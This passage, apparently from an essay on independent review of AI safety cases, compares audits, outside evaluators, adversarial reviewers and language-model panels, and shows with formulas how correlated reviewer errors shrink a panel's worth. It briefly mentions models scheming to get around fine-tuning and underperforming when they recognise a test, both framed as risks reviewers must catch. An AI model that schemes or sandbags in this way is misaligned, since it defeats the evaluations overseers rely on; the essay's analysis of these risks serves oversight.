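Such an audit could help counter release pressure. If a developer committed to three weeks of elicitation in its framework but recorded only three days, an auditor could report the difference. But a developer could comply fully with a framework that described the wrong attacker, and all four subclaims could still be false. The Nimrod review's warning about paper safety applies here too.

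The law also requires a transparency report no later than each new model's release, and the report must describe the extent of any involvement by outside evaluators. This description would be most informative if it included the number of testing days, the model version and the tests that the evaluators chose themselves.

The table compares the five kinds of check. Individual arrangements vary, and the entries for Illinois are expectations.

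| | Second elicitation team | Government institute | Contractor | Embedded evaluators | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Developer grants it before release | Developer grants it, perhaps not for the final version | Developer grants it | Broad, with exceptions | Probably mainly records |
| Time | Until release, or longer for public models | Usually until release | Sometimes 48 to 72 hours | Six weeks to four months in two OpenAI pilots | One audit a year |
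| Benchmarks and software | Own methods, often the same tasks | Partly its own | Its own, reused for several customers | Largely the developer's | The developer's |
| Threat models | Often the developer's | May include secret attack methods | Partly its own | Within an agreed scope | Those in the framework |
| Payment | Varies | Government | Developer | Developer or outside funds | Developer hires the auditor |
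| Protects best against | Missing techniques | Unlisted threats | Faults in the developer's own tests | Evidence that stays inside the company | Skipped procedures |

### Reviewers who try to defeat the argument

Outsiders can also review the safety case without testing the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend a "dialectical method", in which challengers look for defeaters, or reasons why part of the argument might fail. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who tries to make the strongest case for one side, and the challengers to prosecutors, who are biased the other way.

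In this method, a team from several professions attacks its own argument, followed by colleagues who did not help write it and then by outside reviewers. The developer revises the safety case after each round and records any doubts it can't resolve. Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist, in which they ask whether a chosen proxy task is unusually difficult and encourage the developer to include at least one threat that nobody is discussing.

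The evidence for the method is mostly practitioners' experience. In one case that Barrett and colleagues cite, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the finding to the reviewers' different mindset, including that they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Reviewers with opposing motives can offset each other's bias, but they can still miss errors in the evidence they share. If a laboratory gives the defence and the prosecution the same mistaken DNA result, neither side may ever expose the mistake. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports face this problem. For a review of a 2025 report, METR received an unredacted copy, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR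 also considered answers to more than two dozen questions from its previous review. This is enough to catch weak reasoning or an unsupported claim, but all of this non-public evidence came from Anthropic.

Reading the internal review probably saved METR time, but it made the two reviews less independent. A reviewer who starts with the internal team's objections may spend less effort looking for others. Outside reviewers could write down their own objections before reading anyone else's.

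A favourable review should raise confidence more when the reviewer was more likely to find a flaw. Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a reviewer would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean review lowers that chance to about 8%. If the reviewer shares the developer's assumptions and would find it only 20% of the time, a clean review lowers the chance only to about 26%.

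Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting an objection should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. If the original level allowed for unknown objections, confidence should rise a little above it, because the refutation removes part of what that allowance covered. If it did not, it was too high, and restoring it would repeat the error.

### Can language models serve as independent reviewers?

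Human experts are slow and expensive, so a panel of language models is attractive. Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini copies and a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same question over several rounds. After each round, each copy received a summary of the panel's answers. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least.

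To check the procedure, Barrett and colleagues used 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the site, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is encouraging, especially because the human forecasters could use newer information. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half the events happened, someone who answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

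The panel then assessed eight objections to the cyber template. It gave seven between 62% and 73%, but gave only 19% to the objection that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. The other seven scores could be close together because the risks are similar, or because the model habitually gives similar numbers to plausible-sounding objections. Adding more copies of the model can't show which explanation is right, and the forecasting test doesn't either, because safety-case objections rarely have a recorded outcome.

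Other research gives reason to expect that even different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Looking only at joint errors prevents two accurate models from seeming dependent just because both are usually right. On a four-option question, two models choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

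Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Two other measures of agreement gave similar results. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer can be much more tempting than the others. The cause hardly matters for a safety case, because reviewers who all choose the same wrong answer still mislead the developer.

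Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect this similarity to the use of models as judges. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, assessed 38 other models, including five from its own family, on about 8,700 items each. Their measure of similarity also corrects for accuracy and, unlike the one Kim and colleagues mainly used, accounts for correct answers and the probabilities that models assign.

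Barrett's panel is an extreme case, since all 50 members share both a developer and an architecture. Asking one copy to act as an economist and another as a futurist may vary their reasoning, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Using models from several developers should be better, but if Kim and colleagues are right, choosing each developer's most accurate model may add less diversity than expected. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing language models with human experts, who are more likely to make different mistakes.

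Human reviewers can bring back the same dependence if they rely on AI tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. If a developer and its outside reviewers use similar models to read the same transcripts, both may overlook the same evidence.

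### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of a panel. Suppose *n* reviewers estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of *m* independent reviewers would have variance σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

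m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 independent ones.

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 1.96 | 1.11 |

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent reviewers approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent reviewers.

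The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the developer takes a simple average. ρ has to measure the correlation between reviewers' errors rather than their opinions, since reviewers may agree because the answer is obvious. The agreement rates from Kim and colleagues are therefore not values of ρ.

A developer also cannot estimate the correlation ρ from how closely the panel agrees. Fifty copies of a model might all give estimates about 15 percentage points too high, yet differ by only a few points. To estimate ρ, someone has to test the reviewers on similar questions with known answers.

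The formula also doesn't apply to a search for flaws. If one reviewer finds an untested route to harm and four don't, the developer should investigate the finding rather than average the five opinions. A reviewer whose judgments correlate with the others' is still worth including in a search if they might notice something the others missed.

### Where one more check helps most

A developer that can afford one more independent check should usually spend it on the subclaim whose failure would be least visible from the other evidence. This may not be the subclaim that looked most doubtful at first. In the following example, with invented figures, the new check would find 70% of failures in either subclaim:

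| | Elicitation adequacy | Threat-model coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial doubt | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the existing evidence would expose a failure | 80% | 10% |
| Doubt when that evidence shows no problem | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Doubt when the new check finds no problem either | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Doubt about elicitation was initially twice as large as doubt about coverage, but an extra check on coverage removes almost twice as much of the remaining doubt as one on elicitation. Another team's score or a forecast from earlier models may reveal poor elicitation, but the test results can't reveal an unlisted threat because nobody tested for it. If the developer suspects that the model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, further ordinary tests would reveal little, and the extra check should address the model's behaviour instead.

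To check coverage, the developer could ask outsiders to write a list of threats before they see its own. Suppose the developer lists 20 threats and the outsiders list 15, with 12 on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the developer's 20, or 60%. If their 15 are also 60% of all threats, there are 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, which leaves about two that neither group found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

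The estimate will be too low if both groups miss the same difficult threats. The developer should therefore choose outsiders whose experience differs from its own team's, such as police investigators who have studied real attackers, rather than another group of AI evaluators.
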